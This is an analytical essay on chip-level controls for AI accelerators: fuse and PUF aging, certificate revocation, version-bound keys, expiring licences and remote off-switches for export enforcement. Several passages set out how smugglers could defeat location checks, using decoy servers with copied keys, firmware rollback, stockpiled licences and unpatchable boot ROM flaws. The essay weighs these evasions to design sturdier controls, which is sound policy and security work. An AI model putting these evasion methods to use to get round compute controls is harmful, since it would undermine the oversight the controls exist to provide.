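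To recognize an accelerator without relying on a signature, the manufacturer has to share a secret with it, and so has to keep a database of the secrets for every chip it sells. Nvidia avoids keeping such a database for the H100 by destroying its copies of the chips' private keys. A compromise would be to keep the shared secrets offline and use them only in an emergency.

Any of these designs will take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a security feature built into the hardware needs one to four years to reach all leading accelerator designs, and that each older generation then stays useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had begun in 2026, the changeover would finish between about 2030 and 2034, though many older chips would still be running.

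### Do the fuses wear out?

To set a common type of fuse, the factory forces a current through a narrow link until the metal atoms move and its resistance rises. The chip later reads a high resistance as a 1 and a low one as a 0. A badly blown link can end up with a resistance in between, and may read differently as the chip ages. In some memory chips of the 1970s, blown links grew back.

Manufacturers usually test modern fuses by baking them for around 1,000 hours and extrapolating from the results. They rarely publish failure rates from the field, but the indirect evidence is reassuring. GPUs also use fuses for ordinary settings, such as which defective cores to leave switched off, so unreliable fuses would cause GPUs to fail. The operators of the Delta cluster replaced only six of more than 1,000 GPUs.

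Error correction handles most of the remaining fuse failures. OpenTitan, another open-source security chip, stores each 16 bits of fuse data with six check bits, which can repair any single error among the 22. If one fuse in a million failed within ten years, about one chip in 2,600 would lose a 384-bit key without correction. With correction, a chip would lose the key only if two fuses failed in the same group of 22, which would happen to about one chip in 180 million. These figures assume that fuses fail independently, which would not be true in a bad production batch.

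Some chips store no key and instead use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that produces a secret from tiny random differences in manufacturing. In the most common kind, the chip switches on a block of memory and reads which cells come up as 0 and which as 1. Most cells come up the same way each time, but some don't, and a cell's likelihood of coming up as 0 or 1 drifts as its transistors are used.

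For their 2020 paper, *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Rui Wang and colleagues measured the drift by switching 16 small Arduino boards on and off for two years at normal temperature and voltage. The share of cells that differed from the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%. The increase was modest, but an accelerator runs much hotter than an Arduino board and has to last at least three times as long as the test did.

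The chip tolerates wrong cells by spreading each bit of the key over many cells. At the factory it stores helper data, which record how to combine the cells into the key but are not supposed to reveal it. In a simple version, a majority vote of 15 cells sets each bit. If 3% of cells are wrong at random, the chip fails to rebuild a 256-bit key about once in 1.1 million attempts. At 6% it fails about once in 5,300 attempts, and it can try again after a failure. Real designs use more efficient codes. Cells that have drifted permanently are a bigger problem than random errors because they will be wrong on the next attempt too. Roel Maes and Vincent van der Leest showed in 2014 that a chip can counteract the drift by storing the opposite of each cell's starting value while it runs, so that aging strengthens the cell's tendency to start at its original value.

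Wear in the random number generator could be more dangerous than wear in the fuses. ECDSA needs a new secret random number for every signature, and if those numbers become even slightly predictable, an attacker with enough signatures can calculate the private key. A chip can test its generator while running, or avoid relying on it by computing each number from the message and the private key.

A worn-out fuse or PUF, by contrast, stops the chip from signing but doesn't help anyone forge a reply. The regulator can treat the chip like any other card that the owner reports as dead.

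## What can be revoked after a break?

Revocation means telling verifiers to stop accepting a key, a certificate or a firmware version. It doesn't disable the chip. For example, a smuggler might run an accelerator in Shenzhen and hide its location by having a computer in Kuala Lumpur answer the checks in its place. If Nvidia revokes the accelerator's certificate, that computer stops passing the checks, but the accelerator runs as fast as before.

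How much security this restores depends on what broke.

| What broke | What verifiers refuse | What honest owners must do | What security returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | That chip's certificate | Replace the chip if they were unlucky enough to own it | All of it, for every other chip |
| Firmware on a whole model | The flawed versions and the keys that belong to them | Install an update by a deadline | Nearly all of it, if the root secrets stayed safe |
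| Boot ROM or circuits of a whole model | Every chip of the model, or none | Nothing they do to the chip will help | None that rests on the chip's own key |

### When one chip's key leaks

Say investigators search an office in Kuala Lumpur and find a small computer holding the identity key of one H100. Nvidia can revoke that chip's certificate, and verifiers find out through an online status check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the procedure:

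1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and its identity key. Nvidia's driver supplies three more, for the authority that provisioned the chip, for the chip model and for Nvidia's root.
2. The verifier swaps the root certificate for its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
3. It tests the signatures up to the root and asks Nvidia's status service about the certificates.
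4. If every signature is valid and Nvidia has revoked nothing in the chain, the verifier requests the attestation report.

The status service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verifier can include a random number in its request and check that the response contains the same number, so nobody can replay a "good" response from before the revocation.

A regulator also has to decide what to do when the status service doesn't respond. Web browsers often accept the certificate in that case, which would be a bad rule here. The regulator should check the status with Nvidia directly instead of trusting software on the owner's machine. It should also be careful with stored status data. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost that keeps this data on the customer's premises, for example for isolated networks. If a regulator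 relied on such a store, a revoked chip would keep passing until the next refresh.

Revocation usually harms no honest owner, because the person who extracted the key owned the chip. The exceptions are someone who bought the chip second-hand and an owner whose key leaked from a factory or repair shop. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises anyone whose GPU fails the revocation check to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Replacing a $30,000 chip is expensive, so a second-hand buyer would be wise to check its revocation status before paying.

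Not every manufacturer's certificates can be revoked chip by chip. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) gives every EPYC processor's attestation certificate the serial number zero. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, so an entry on AMD's list can't single out one processor. To refuse one processor, a verifier has to keep its own list of blocked hardware identifiers, which the certificates also contain. Keeping such a list is easy, but someone has to plan for it before the first key leaks.

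### When firmware is flawed across a model

Certificates show which chip is replying, but a genuine chip may be running flawed firmware. Nvidia checks for this with reference values, a list of the hashes that approved firmware should produce. An attestation report contains 64 measurement records, most of which are useful only when compared with these values. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed reference file for each and compares the hashes. If Nvidia finds a flaw in a version, it can revoke the certificate for that version's reference file, and reports from that version stop passing. In its guide, Nvidia tells owners to switch to an unrevoked version.

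Reference values can also cause false alarms. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by setting fuses, which changes their measurements. Nvidia warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the repair as legitimate, so a healthy GPU can fail attestation. A regulator who treated every failure as evidence of smuggling would wrongly suspect the owners of these repaired GPUs.

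Refusing the old firmware version isn't enough if an attacker used its flaw to copy a key. The attacker could put the key on another computer and sign a report that lists the new version's hashes. Intel and AMD deal with this by tying keys to firmware versions, so an update changes the key as well as the code.

AMD's scheme is the easier one to write down. Shen and Qin set it out for EPYC Milan, whose firmware versions have security numbers from 0 to 255. Let s(v) be the secret for version v, and H a hash function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. In slightly simplified form,

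s(255) = the chip's root seed

s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

The boot ROM applies the hash function H to the root seed 255 − v times, where v is the version number, and passes on only the result. Version 10 receives the result of 245 hashes and version 11 the result of 244. Version 11 can calculate version 10's secret by hashing its own once more, but version 10 would have to run H backward to get version 11's. AMD repeats the chain for three layers of updatable code.

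This property would be very useful for location verification. Suppose an accelerator uses the same scheme, and a flaw in version 10 lets smugglers copy s(10) to computers in Kuala Lumpur. The manufacturer releases version 11, and after a deadline the regulator accepts only version 11's keys. The smugglers can install the update on their accelerator in Shenzhen, but the new secret stays inside it because version 11 doesn't have the flaw. The computers in Kuala Lumpur can't calculate the new key, and forwarding the challenge to Shenzhen takes too long. Every copy of the old secret becomes useless, even if the regulator doesn't know which chips' secrets were copied.

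The H100 has part of this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that it derives its attestation key from a secret fused into the chip, mixed with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. But the identity key stays the same, so a firmware flaw that exposed it would defeat the scheme. The scheme therefore depends on whether the chip locks the identity key away before running any code that might need patching.

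Many chips also block a return to older firmware once a newer version is installed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has this rollback protection. The protection needs a secure, permanent record of the oldest version allowed. It stops owners from reinstalling a flawed version, but only if they have installed the update.

#### How long a recovery takes

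Intel calls its process TCB recovery. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and firmware that an attestation depends on. According to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, each processor's certification key is specific to both the processor and its TCB. After an update, Intel issues new certificates and new data for verifiers to check them against.

Such recoveries have become routine. Intel's recovery counter rose from 17 in February 2024 to 21 in February 2026, or two a year, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*. At that rate, a processor in service for six years would go through about a dozen, although not every recovery affects every model. Some fixes take effect while the server runs, but others require a restart and new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer.

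Verifiers can ask for the new data on the day Intel discloses a flaw, but those that keep the default setting get it 12 months later. For the flaws disclosed on February 10, 2026, verifiers on the default setting will keep accepting unpatched machines until February 10, 2027. A verifier can also give owners a shorter grace period by keeping its old data until it expires, typically after 30 days, according to Intel's guidance.

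A one-year deadline is far too long for location verification, because a smuggler could use a published flaw for the whole year, though it is reasonable for a cloud company that has to schedule restarts across a continent. But if the deadline is so short that honest owners miss it for 3% of a million chips (an invented figure), the regulator has to find the smuggled chips among about 30,000 that are merely late. The regulator therefore wants the shortest deadline that nearly all honest owners can meet.

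### When no update can reach the flaw

Version-bound keys protect a chip only while the root secret is safe and the new firmware is harder to steal keys from than the old. An unpatchable flaw can undermine either condition.

Shen and Qin's software attack extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan chips, which exposed the secrets for every firmware version, including versions that don't exist yet. AMD lets customers download certificates for unreleased firmware to make upgrades smoother, so an attacker with the seed can get a valid certificate for a future version the same way a customer would.

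AMD doesn't think this calls for a fix. In April 2026, it told the researchers that the seed extraction depends on an earlier attack, MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that was mitigated in 2021 and is impossible on modern EPYC firmware. This is correct for a server running modern firmware, but the mitigation does little for a verifier who suspects the server's owner. Shen and Qin point out that Milan's boot ROM has no rollback protection and can't acquire any, so a dishonest owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and then forge reports that appear to come from the newest version.

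Intel has an equivalent secret, the Root Provisioning Key. The heise online article *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies extracted one from a processor after several years of work. Heise nevertheless considered attacks unlikely.

The memory-bus attacks undermine the other condition. Intel could revoke a stolen attestation key and have the processor derive a new one, but no update can fix the memory encryption, so the attacker could steal the new key with the same $1,000 of equipment.

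Vendors can sometimes mitigate a mistake in permanent code. In 2025 AMD disclosed that the part of its processors' ROM that checks microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, didn't verify signatures properly. AMD mitigated the flaw with new microcode and, on some machines, new security firmware, and customers can confirm from the attestation report that a machine has the fix. It helped that AMD could supply code that closed the flaw early enough and could give the fixed machines a different version number. An assessment of a boot ROM flaw should therefore start with whether it gives an attacker the root secret or lets him run code before any patch takes effect.

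If it does, the verifier can still revoke the whole chip model. One of the five certificates in Nvidia's chain covers the model, and revoking it would invalidate every chip of that model, including those of honest owners, who would have no update to install.

### Would anyone notice a copied key?

Revoking a single chip's certificate requires someone to know that its key has leaked, and the owner won't report it. The regulator can look for leaks by checking whether the same chip identity appears in two distant places. If a chip gives a fast, valid reply to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur and another to one in Frankfurt an hour later, somebody has copied its key, because the cities are about 10,000 km apart and the flight takes roughly 11 hours. This method needs only the regulator's log of its own checks, and it would catch a careless smuggler who connected the real accelerator to the verification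 system by mistake.

A careful smuggler keeps the real chip offline, so only the decoy at the approved site responds to location checks. The chip's new operator loses very little by keeping it offline, because an accelerator can train a model without attesting to anything. More frequent checks don't help, since the decoy responds to those as well.

Changing the secret at every check wouldn't solve the problem either. If the chip and the server agreed on a new secret each time, the original and a copy would hold different secrets as soon as one of them missed a check. Banks and messaging apps use versions of this idea to detect cloned devices. But it works only if the original eventually tries to answer with its outdated secret, so a decoy that answers every check would go undetected.

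Failure statistics may work better for the regulator, because decoys don't wear out the way GPUs do. At the 0.82% annual replacement rate calculated for the Delta cluster's H100s, a site with 1,000 accelerators should replace about eight a year. The chance of replacing none is about 0.03%, so a year without replacements would justify a visit. At a site with 100 accelerators the chance is 44%, so that record would not show that anything is wrong. A smuggler who understands this can retire a few decoys each year and report them as dead, so the method works best against smugglers who don't anticipate it.

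Class breaks are easier to notice when researchers publish them or when second-hand prices jump, as they did for the CMP 170HX, but the regulator can't learn from either sign which chips somebody has copied.

### The class-break dilemma

In an illustrative fleet of one million chips of the same model, smugglers have diverted 2%, or 20,000. Someone then publishes a cheap attack on the boot ROM that copies any chip's key. If the regulator keeps accepting the model's keys, decoys can use copied keys to pass location checks for all 20,000 diverted chips. If it revokes them, 980,000 honest chips lose their proof of location, or 49 for every smuggled chip.

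Revocation wouldn't identify the smugglers. Before the break, a diverted chip stood out because it couldn't reply quickly enough. Afterward, it is one of a million chips that can't prove where they are. The regulator's best estimate is that any one chip has a 2% chance of being in the wrong country, the same as if it accepted replies that every smuggler could fake. Revocation is still useful because it stops people from relying on worthless evidence, but it doesn't produce any new evidence.

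The choice is less stark while only some smugglers can use the attack. Let d be the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, p the chance that an honest chip passes a check and q the chance that a diverted one does. The chance that a chip that passes is nevertheless diverted is

dq ÷ (dq + (1 − d)p)

The table uses d = 2% and an invented p of 95%. Its last column is the matching figure for chips that fail.

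| Share of diverted chips that pass (q) | Chance that a passing chip is diverted | Chance that a failing chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, keys still sound | 0.02% | 29% |
| 50%, half the smugglers have the attack | 1.1% | 17% |
| 95%, nearly all have it | 2% | 2% |

When half the smugglers use the attack, a pass is much weaker evidence than it was, but a failure is still a good reason to inspect. Revoking the whole model at that point would discard a test that still finds 10,000 diverted chips. A regulator would do better to keep running the checks, stop treating a pass as proof, and revoke fully only when failures no longer point to smugglers. However, q is hard to estimate because smugglers who have the attack hide it.

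Revoking part of the fleet can also reduce the damage. If 15,000 of the 20,000 diverted chips were registered in three countries where only 100,000 of the million chips are registered, refusing the keys of chips registered there would affect 85,000 honest chips instead of 980,000. That is fewer than six for each smuggled chip. Owners in those countries would object, with some justification, that they were being punished for their neighbors' smuggling, and smugglers would register the next batch somewhere else.

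#### What replacement would cost

The remaining way to restore trust in the chip's own key is to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They were considering agreements between states, in which a government might insist on hardware it could trust. The price looks far too high for export enforcement. If smugglers had diverted 2% of those chips, replacing the whole fleet would cost $1.5 million per diverted chip.

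The figure probably overstates the loss for an aging fleet. Owners would have replaced a five-year-old H100 soon anyway, and a newer accelerator does more work for the money, so they would need fewer than four million. But they couldn't save money by buying used H100s, because those would have the same flaw. Manufacturers would also need time to produce millions of extra chips, and their other customers would have to wait.

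Even at a quarter of the estimate, it is hard to imagine a government ordering this because of a boot ROM flaw. A regulator is much more likely to tolerate the broken keys or turn to evidence that doesn't depend on them.

### How others have recovered

Estonia made the most impressive recovery, after the ROCA flaw made it possible to calculate the private keys of some 750,000 identity cards from their public keys. Researchers warned the government at the end of August 2017. The government closed the public directory of the cards' public keys to make attacks harder, and started issuing updates in late October. At midnight on November 3 it suspended the certificates of every affected card. People could still update a suspended card, at home or in an office, until the end of March 2018, when the government revoked the certificates that remained. Close to half a million cards got new keys, including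 the great majority of those used online.

This was possible because of several conditions that an accelerator might not meet. The flaw was in the code that generated RSA keys, and the cards could also use elliptic curves, which it didn't affect. Each card shared a separate secret with its issuer, so the update didn't have to rely on the flawed key. The cardholders also wanted the update, because without it they couldn't sign documents or log in to government services from home. A smuggler has strong reason to refuse an update to an accelerator, unless something he values stops working without it.

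Android phones illustrate the problem with revoking a key that many devices share. Phones use attestation keys to prove to apps, such as banking apps, that nobody has tampered with their software. For years, manufacturers installed the same key in large batches of phones, typically 100,000 or so, to prevent apps from using it to track individuals. When a key leaked, people who had modified their phones shared it to make them look unmodified. Google could put the key on its public revocation list, but then every unmodified phone in the batch also lost the ability to prove its software was intact.

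Google responded by no longer putting these keys in phones at the factory. Under a system it made mandatory for phones launching with Android 13, the factory records only a public key unique to each phone. The phone generates its own attestation keys, and Google's servers issue short-lived certificates for them. If Google learns that someone has broken one phone, it can stop issuing certificates to that phone without affecting others. The same design would suit accelerators, which have to contact a server for location checks anyway. One weakness of the design is that a thief who copies a phone's underlying key can keep requesting certificates until Google notices.

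The film industry has had the least success with revocation. Its AACS system encrypts Blu-ray discs and gives every licensed player a set of keys. To revoke a player, the licensing body changes the data on new discs so that the player's keys no longer unlock them. In early 2007 hackers took keys from software players, and the licensing body revoked those keys. Honest customers had to install a free update to play new films. In May, someone published a working key for the new discs at about the time they reached the shops. The revocation did not protect discs already sold, because no one can change the data pressed into them.

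SlySoft sold copying software and kept its keys secret, so the licensing body didn't know which players the keys came from and couldn't easily revoke them. Export regulators would face the same problem with a smuggler who never publishes his attack.

Later, 4K Blu-ray discs used a new version, AACS2, and the PowerDVD player protected its keys with Intel's SGX. By then Intel had a working recovery scheme, and verifiers could tell an outdated machine from a patched one. Even so, sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated machine, extracted the machine's attestation keys and used them to get AACS2 keys from the player's provisioning process. A stricter service would have refused that machine, but it would also have refused the machines of paying customers who hadn't installed Intel's updates.

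## Can expiring licences keep old chips up to date?

An owner who benefits from a flaw will not install the patch. If the regulator stops accepting the old firmware, a smuggler with an accelerator in Shenzhen and a decoy in Kuala Lumpur can report the chip as broken and keep using it.

Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. The licence is a signed message that lets a chip run for a limited time, provided its firmware is recent enough. When the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another, so an owner who refuses updates loses full use of the chip.

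### How a renewal works

Petrie and Aarne describe licences that set a minimum firmware version. Combined with the random challenge that Petrie uses in his off-switch, a renewal could go like this:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority decides whether this chip should go on running.
3. If so, it signs a licence containing the nonce, the length of the term and the lowest firmware version it will accept.
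4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the lowest accepted version with its own.
5. If everything is in order, the chip runs until the term ends. Otherwise it stops, or drops to a fraction of its speed.

The nonce prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The authority never sends an "off" command, because the owner, who controls the chip's connections, could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that refusing to renew is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

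Licences would make the version-bound keys of the previous section much more useful. The authority could renew licences only for chips that have recently passed a location check. Once the manufacturer patched the flaw that let the smuggler copy his key, the decoy would start to fail its checks, and the accelerator in Shenzhen would stop when its current licence expired, whether or not the smuggler installed the patch.

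Until there is a patch, though, licensing doesn't catch him, because the decoy passes the location checks and he can forward the accelerator's nonce to the authority and send the licence back to Shenzhen.

### Counters and clocks

The owner could install the patch, collect a licence and then reinstall the flawed firmware. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest firmware version the chip will accept in a counter that can only go up. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* recommends checking that the counter has gone up after an update, ideally by having the chip attest to its value.

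The counter also allows updates to versions with known flaws. If a chip's counter stands at 7, the owner can deliberately install version 9, even years after version 10 fixed a flaw in it, because version 9 is genuine and newer than 7. A licence that requires version 10 would stop him, as long as version 9 enforces it.

Expiring licences may not keep old chips up to date, because the flawed firmware may also be what checks the licence. This is a serious weakness. If the flaw lets an owner run his own code at the firmware level, he can skip the check and never need another licence. The check therefore belongs in separate hardware. Petrie and Aarne would put it in a small auxiliary processor, simple enough for outsiders to audit.

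Licensing is also hard to add to chips already sold, because the owner has to install the firmware update that adds it. *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might well persuade a cloud company, but not a smuggler, who has no warranty.

The chip has to detect when its licence has expired, even though the owner controls its power supply. One option is a protected clock, which needs a battery to keep time while the chip is unplugged. Another is to count the chip's clock cycles. The example licence in *Near-Term Enforcement* allows 10^15 cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

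A licence that expires after a set number of cycles has no calendar expiry date, so an owner could save it for later. They could get a licence in January, leave it unused until researchers publish a flaw in June, and then run the chip unpatched for the whole term. The same design discards the rest of a partly used licence when the chip loses power, but this doesn't affect licences that the owner hasn't started. Under that design, regulators could make stockpiling harder by issuing more licences only after the chip attests that it has used the earlier ones, though an owner could still keep the latest one in reserve.

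Nvidia already guards against clock tampering in its software licences. A licence request fails if the clocks of the customer's machine and the licence server differ by more than ten minutes, according to Nvidia's notes on its virtual GPU software. This check would be weaker against an owner who ran both machines, because the owner could presumably set both clocks back.

### How long should a licence last?

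Suppose licences last three months and the manufacturer releases a patch on March 2. A chip that renewed on March 1 can run the old firmware until the end of May. If renewals are spread evenly and every owner delays as long as possible, a third of the chips have to update within the first month, and the average delay is about six weeks. If a chip can store its next licence in advance, the longest delay doubles.

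Three months is much better than the 12 months that Intel allows by default, but a smuggler can still use a published attack during that time. The authority has to choose a licence's term before it knows about the flaw, because the owner could also block any message that shortens the licence later.

| Licence term | Longest delay after a patch | Licences per chip over six years | Licences a day for a million chips |
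|---|---|---|---|
| One day | One day | About 2,190 | 1,000,000 |
| One week | One week | About 310 | About 143,000 |
| One month | One month | 72 | About 33,000 |
| Three months | Three months | 24 | About 11,000 |

A computer can easily sign a million licences a day, so shorter terms are a burden mainly because they leave less time to recover when something goes wrong. If chips renew halfway through each term, those with three-month licences can survive a six-week failure of the licensing service, while those with one-day licences can survive only a 12-hour failure. Owners also need time to test a patch, since a bad one could take down a data centre.

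Permanent memory can also limit how many licences a chip can use. In one version of *Near-Term Enforcement*'s design, the chip records used licences by setting fuses, and it may have only tens or hundreds of fuses available for this. That is enough for 24 licences but not for 2,190. A chip that issues nonces doesn't need this record.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests varying the term, although it applies the time limit to the firmware rather than to a separate licence. The first firmware versions might expire after a month, because they are the most likely to have bugs, and later ones after three months or more. An old chip may need shorter terms again near the end of its life, when attacks on it are cheapest, but by then the manufacturer may have lost interest in supporting it.

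#### Chips without an internet connection

A licence is a small file, so an owner can use a storage device to carry it to a disconnected chip. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Licences could then arrive frequently without any risk of the chip's data leaving by the same route.

With nonce-based licences, the chip must send out a nonce before it can receive a licence. Petrie estimates that his design would send out about 10 kilobytes per request and concedes that this may worry operators of isolated data centers. Numbered licences need no outgoing message, but they bring back the problem of recording which ones the chip has used.

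Nvidia's software licensing shows one compromise. Customers can get licences from Nvidia's cloud or run a licence server on their own premises. According to Nvidia's License System documentation, the file downloaded for such a server is valid for three years. That is convenient for customers but far too long to force anyone to install a patch.

The problem is smaller for ping-based location verification, because a chip that has to answer timed messages is already connected. Offline delivery would mostly be a backup for when the network fails.

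### Who has to sign?

With a k-of-n rule, a chip accepts an update or a licence only if at least k of n designated organizations have signed it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief needs three keys to approve malicious firmware, and three organizations must refuse to sign a patch to block it. A 5-of-5 rule forces a thief to steal all five keys, but it also lets any one organization block every update and licence. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals.

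Petrie and Aarne would let the threshold depend on the type of update, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and fewer signatures for changing a setting within agreed limits. Urgent security patches should probably have a low threshold too, since attackers could exploit the flaw while signatures are being collected.

For signatories that are rival states, *International Security Applications* proposes that all of them must approve new firmware, but that some fraction, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current version if they can't agree. Without extensions, a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign anything and let the firmware on everyone else's chips expire.

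Extensions also create a risk that a few signatories will publicly approve a new version but secretly extend the old one for their own data centers. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority of signatories makes this harder. The paper also suggests keeping each signatory's key in a device that records what it has signed and will not sign two conflicting versions, but leaves the details to further research.

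An export-control scheme could work with fewer parties. If both the manufacturer and the export regulator had to sign firmware, someone who stole Nvidia's key still couldn't approve it alone.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Attackers could focus on a single licence check, so Petrie's embedded off-switch repeats the check in thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, verifies its own licence and keeps its own usage allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, goes up with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing some small but necessary job, such as directing data left or right.

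An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks don't need a clock, and they treat everything outside themselves, including the chip's firmware, as untrusted. The basic block stores only a public key, so it has no secret to extract. Petrie's licences don't set a minimum firmware version, but the authority could refuse to sign a licence until the chip attested to a recent version.

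Petrie bases the size of a block on a published circuit for elliptic-curve signatures that needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Ansari thinks this budget looks tight, because smart cards and payment terminals devote a lot of circuit area to protection against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage, and Petrie's figure leaves little room for it. The criticism is only partly convincing. Measuring power use wouldn't help an attacker here, because a block that checks signatures with a public key holds no secrets. Voltage attacks are a real concern, because they could make a block accept a bad licence or corrupt the block's allowance. But even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the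 chip, and a designer could settle for 1,000. The criticism is more a reason to expect larger or fewer blocks than to reject the idea.

Identical blocks would also share any design mistake, so Petrie would mix several types, some of them quantum-resistant. One type uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence has to contain 50 of those bits, and the nonce determines which ones. Every licence therefore reveals up to 50 more bits to the owner.

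Petrie assumes that a chip uses about 100 licences over five years. At worst, these reveal half of its 10,000 stored bits, so an attacker forging a licence has to guess about 25 of the licence's 50 bits. At one guess per second, this takes about a year. If the chip stays in use for nine years, it uses 180 licences at the same rate, which reveal up to 9,000 bits. The attacker then has to guess only about five bits, which takes half a minute. Storing 20,000 bits would solve the problem, but the manufacturer has to decide to do so before making the chip.

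### A signing key that nobody can replace

Petrie puts the authority's public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern that the factory prints on the chip. Nobody can change the key after that, so the matching private key has to stay secret until the last chip retires. In the earlier example, that would be ten years after the manufacturer fixed the design, or 13 if each chip stays in use for nine years. NIST suggests replacing a private signature key after one to three years.

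The off-switch stores no secret in the chip for an owner to steal, but it makes the authority's key extremely valuable. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences for every chip with the matching public key, which would be a class break without tampering with any chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, all those chips would stop working permanently. Backups protect against that but give thieves more copies to steal.

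The authority would also have to use this key constantly. Petrie estimates the volume by assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A manufacturer can keep its firmware-signing key in a vault and take it out a few times a year, but a key used this often has to be available to machines that are always online.

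Petrie proposes splitting control of the key among several organizations and giving each batch of chips a different key. Separate keys would limit the damage from a theft, although with mask ROM each batch would then need a slightly different circuit pattern. The ROM could also hold a rarely used master key that certifies signing keys, which the authority would replace every year. But a block with no clock and no permanent memory can't distinguish last year's certificate from this year's, so it would keep accepting a stolen signing key after it had been replaced.

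*Near-Term Enforcement* stores the authority's public key in firmware, so an update can replace it. But the chips that matter most are the smuggled ones, and a smuggler with the stolen private key never has to install that update, because he can sign himself a licence that accepts the old firmware.

### Flaws that a licence can't fix

Expiring licences push owners to install patches, so they help little when a flaw can't be patched. With a boot ROM flaw like the one in the Nintendo Switch, an owner could load their own firmware without the licence check. *Near-Term Enforcement* acknowledges that anyone able to load alternative firmware would bypass the entire mechanism. The chip would then run at full speed for as long as it lasted, and the authority could no longer restrict it.

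The licence check would survive this flaw if it ran on a separate processor that had its own sound boot ROM and that the accelerator couldn't work without. Petrie's blocks would too, because they don't rely on firmware. But the authority would still have to decide which chips to renew, and it couldn't trust the chips' attestations if the flaw also exposed their keys.

This is the class-break dilemma again, with worse consequences. Revocation left the 980,000 honest chips in the earlier example unable to prove their location, but withholding licences would stop them from working at all. An authority could hardly do that, so it would probably renew every licence except where an inspector's visit or other evidence pointed to a particular owner.

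#### The risk in a fallback mode

How well a chip works without a licence also affects security. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a research organization, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones. Other proposals would permanently guarantee owners a more useful minimum, so that no authority could make their chips useless.

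A guaranteed fallback mode is only reliable if the authority can't revoke it, but then nobody can force owners to patch its code either. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside. Attackers could let a licence lapse on purpose and spend years studying the fallback mode, which never changes. If they found a way to restore full speed from there, licensing would stop working for that chip model, and if they reached the root key, location verification would fail too. A fallback mode should therefore contain as little code as possible and have no access to the chip's keys.

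The guaranteed speed is also hard to choose. A smuggler might accept a chip that runs at half speed, but a guarantee of 1% is worth little to an honest owner.

### The dispute over remote shutdown

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips.

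MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied in a blog post that the company's chips have backdoors. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that Nvidia should never build such features. It describes a kill switch as a permanent flaw that users can't control and hackers could exploit, and notes that Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found flaws in the chip that allowed tampering, and the built-in access made people distrust the product.

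Some of this doesn't apply to expiring licences, because a published licensing scheme isn't a secret backdoor and has no shutdown command for a hacker to send. But an attacker could stop every chip that depends on the licensing service by disabling the service for longer than the licences last or by destroying its keys. Longer licence terms and backups reduce this risk, but longer terms also delay patches.

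*International Security Applications* suggests three safeguards against abuse. Governments should put these controls only on specialized AI chips, never on personal devices. Small computations could always remain free. A licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so disabling someone's chips would require all of them to agree.

The last of these safeguards doesn't work for export controls. If China were one of the licensing states, it could license every chip smuggled into the country. If it weren't, Chinese customers would have no protection against an American decision to switch off their chips. The arrangement suits a treaty whose members have agreed on the rules, but export controls exist because the United States and China haven't agreed.

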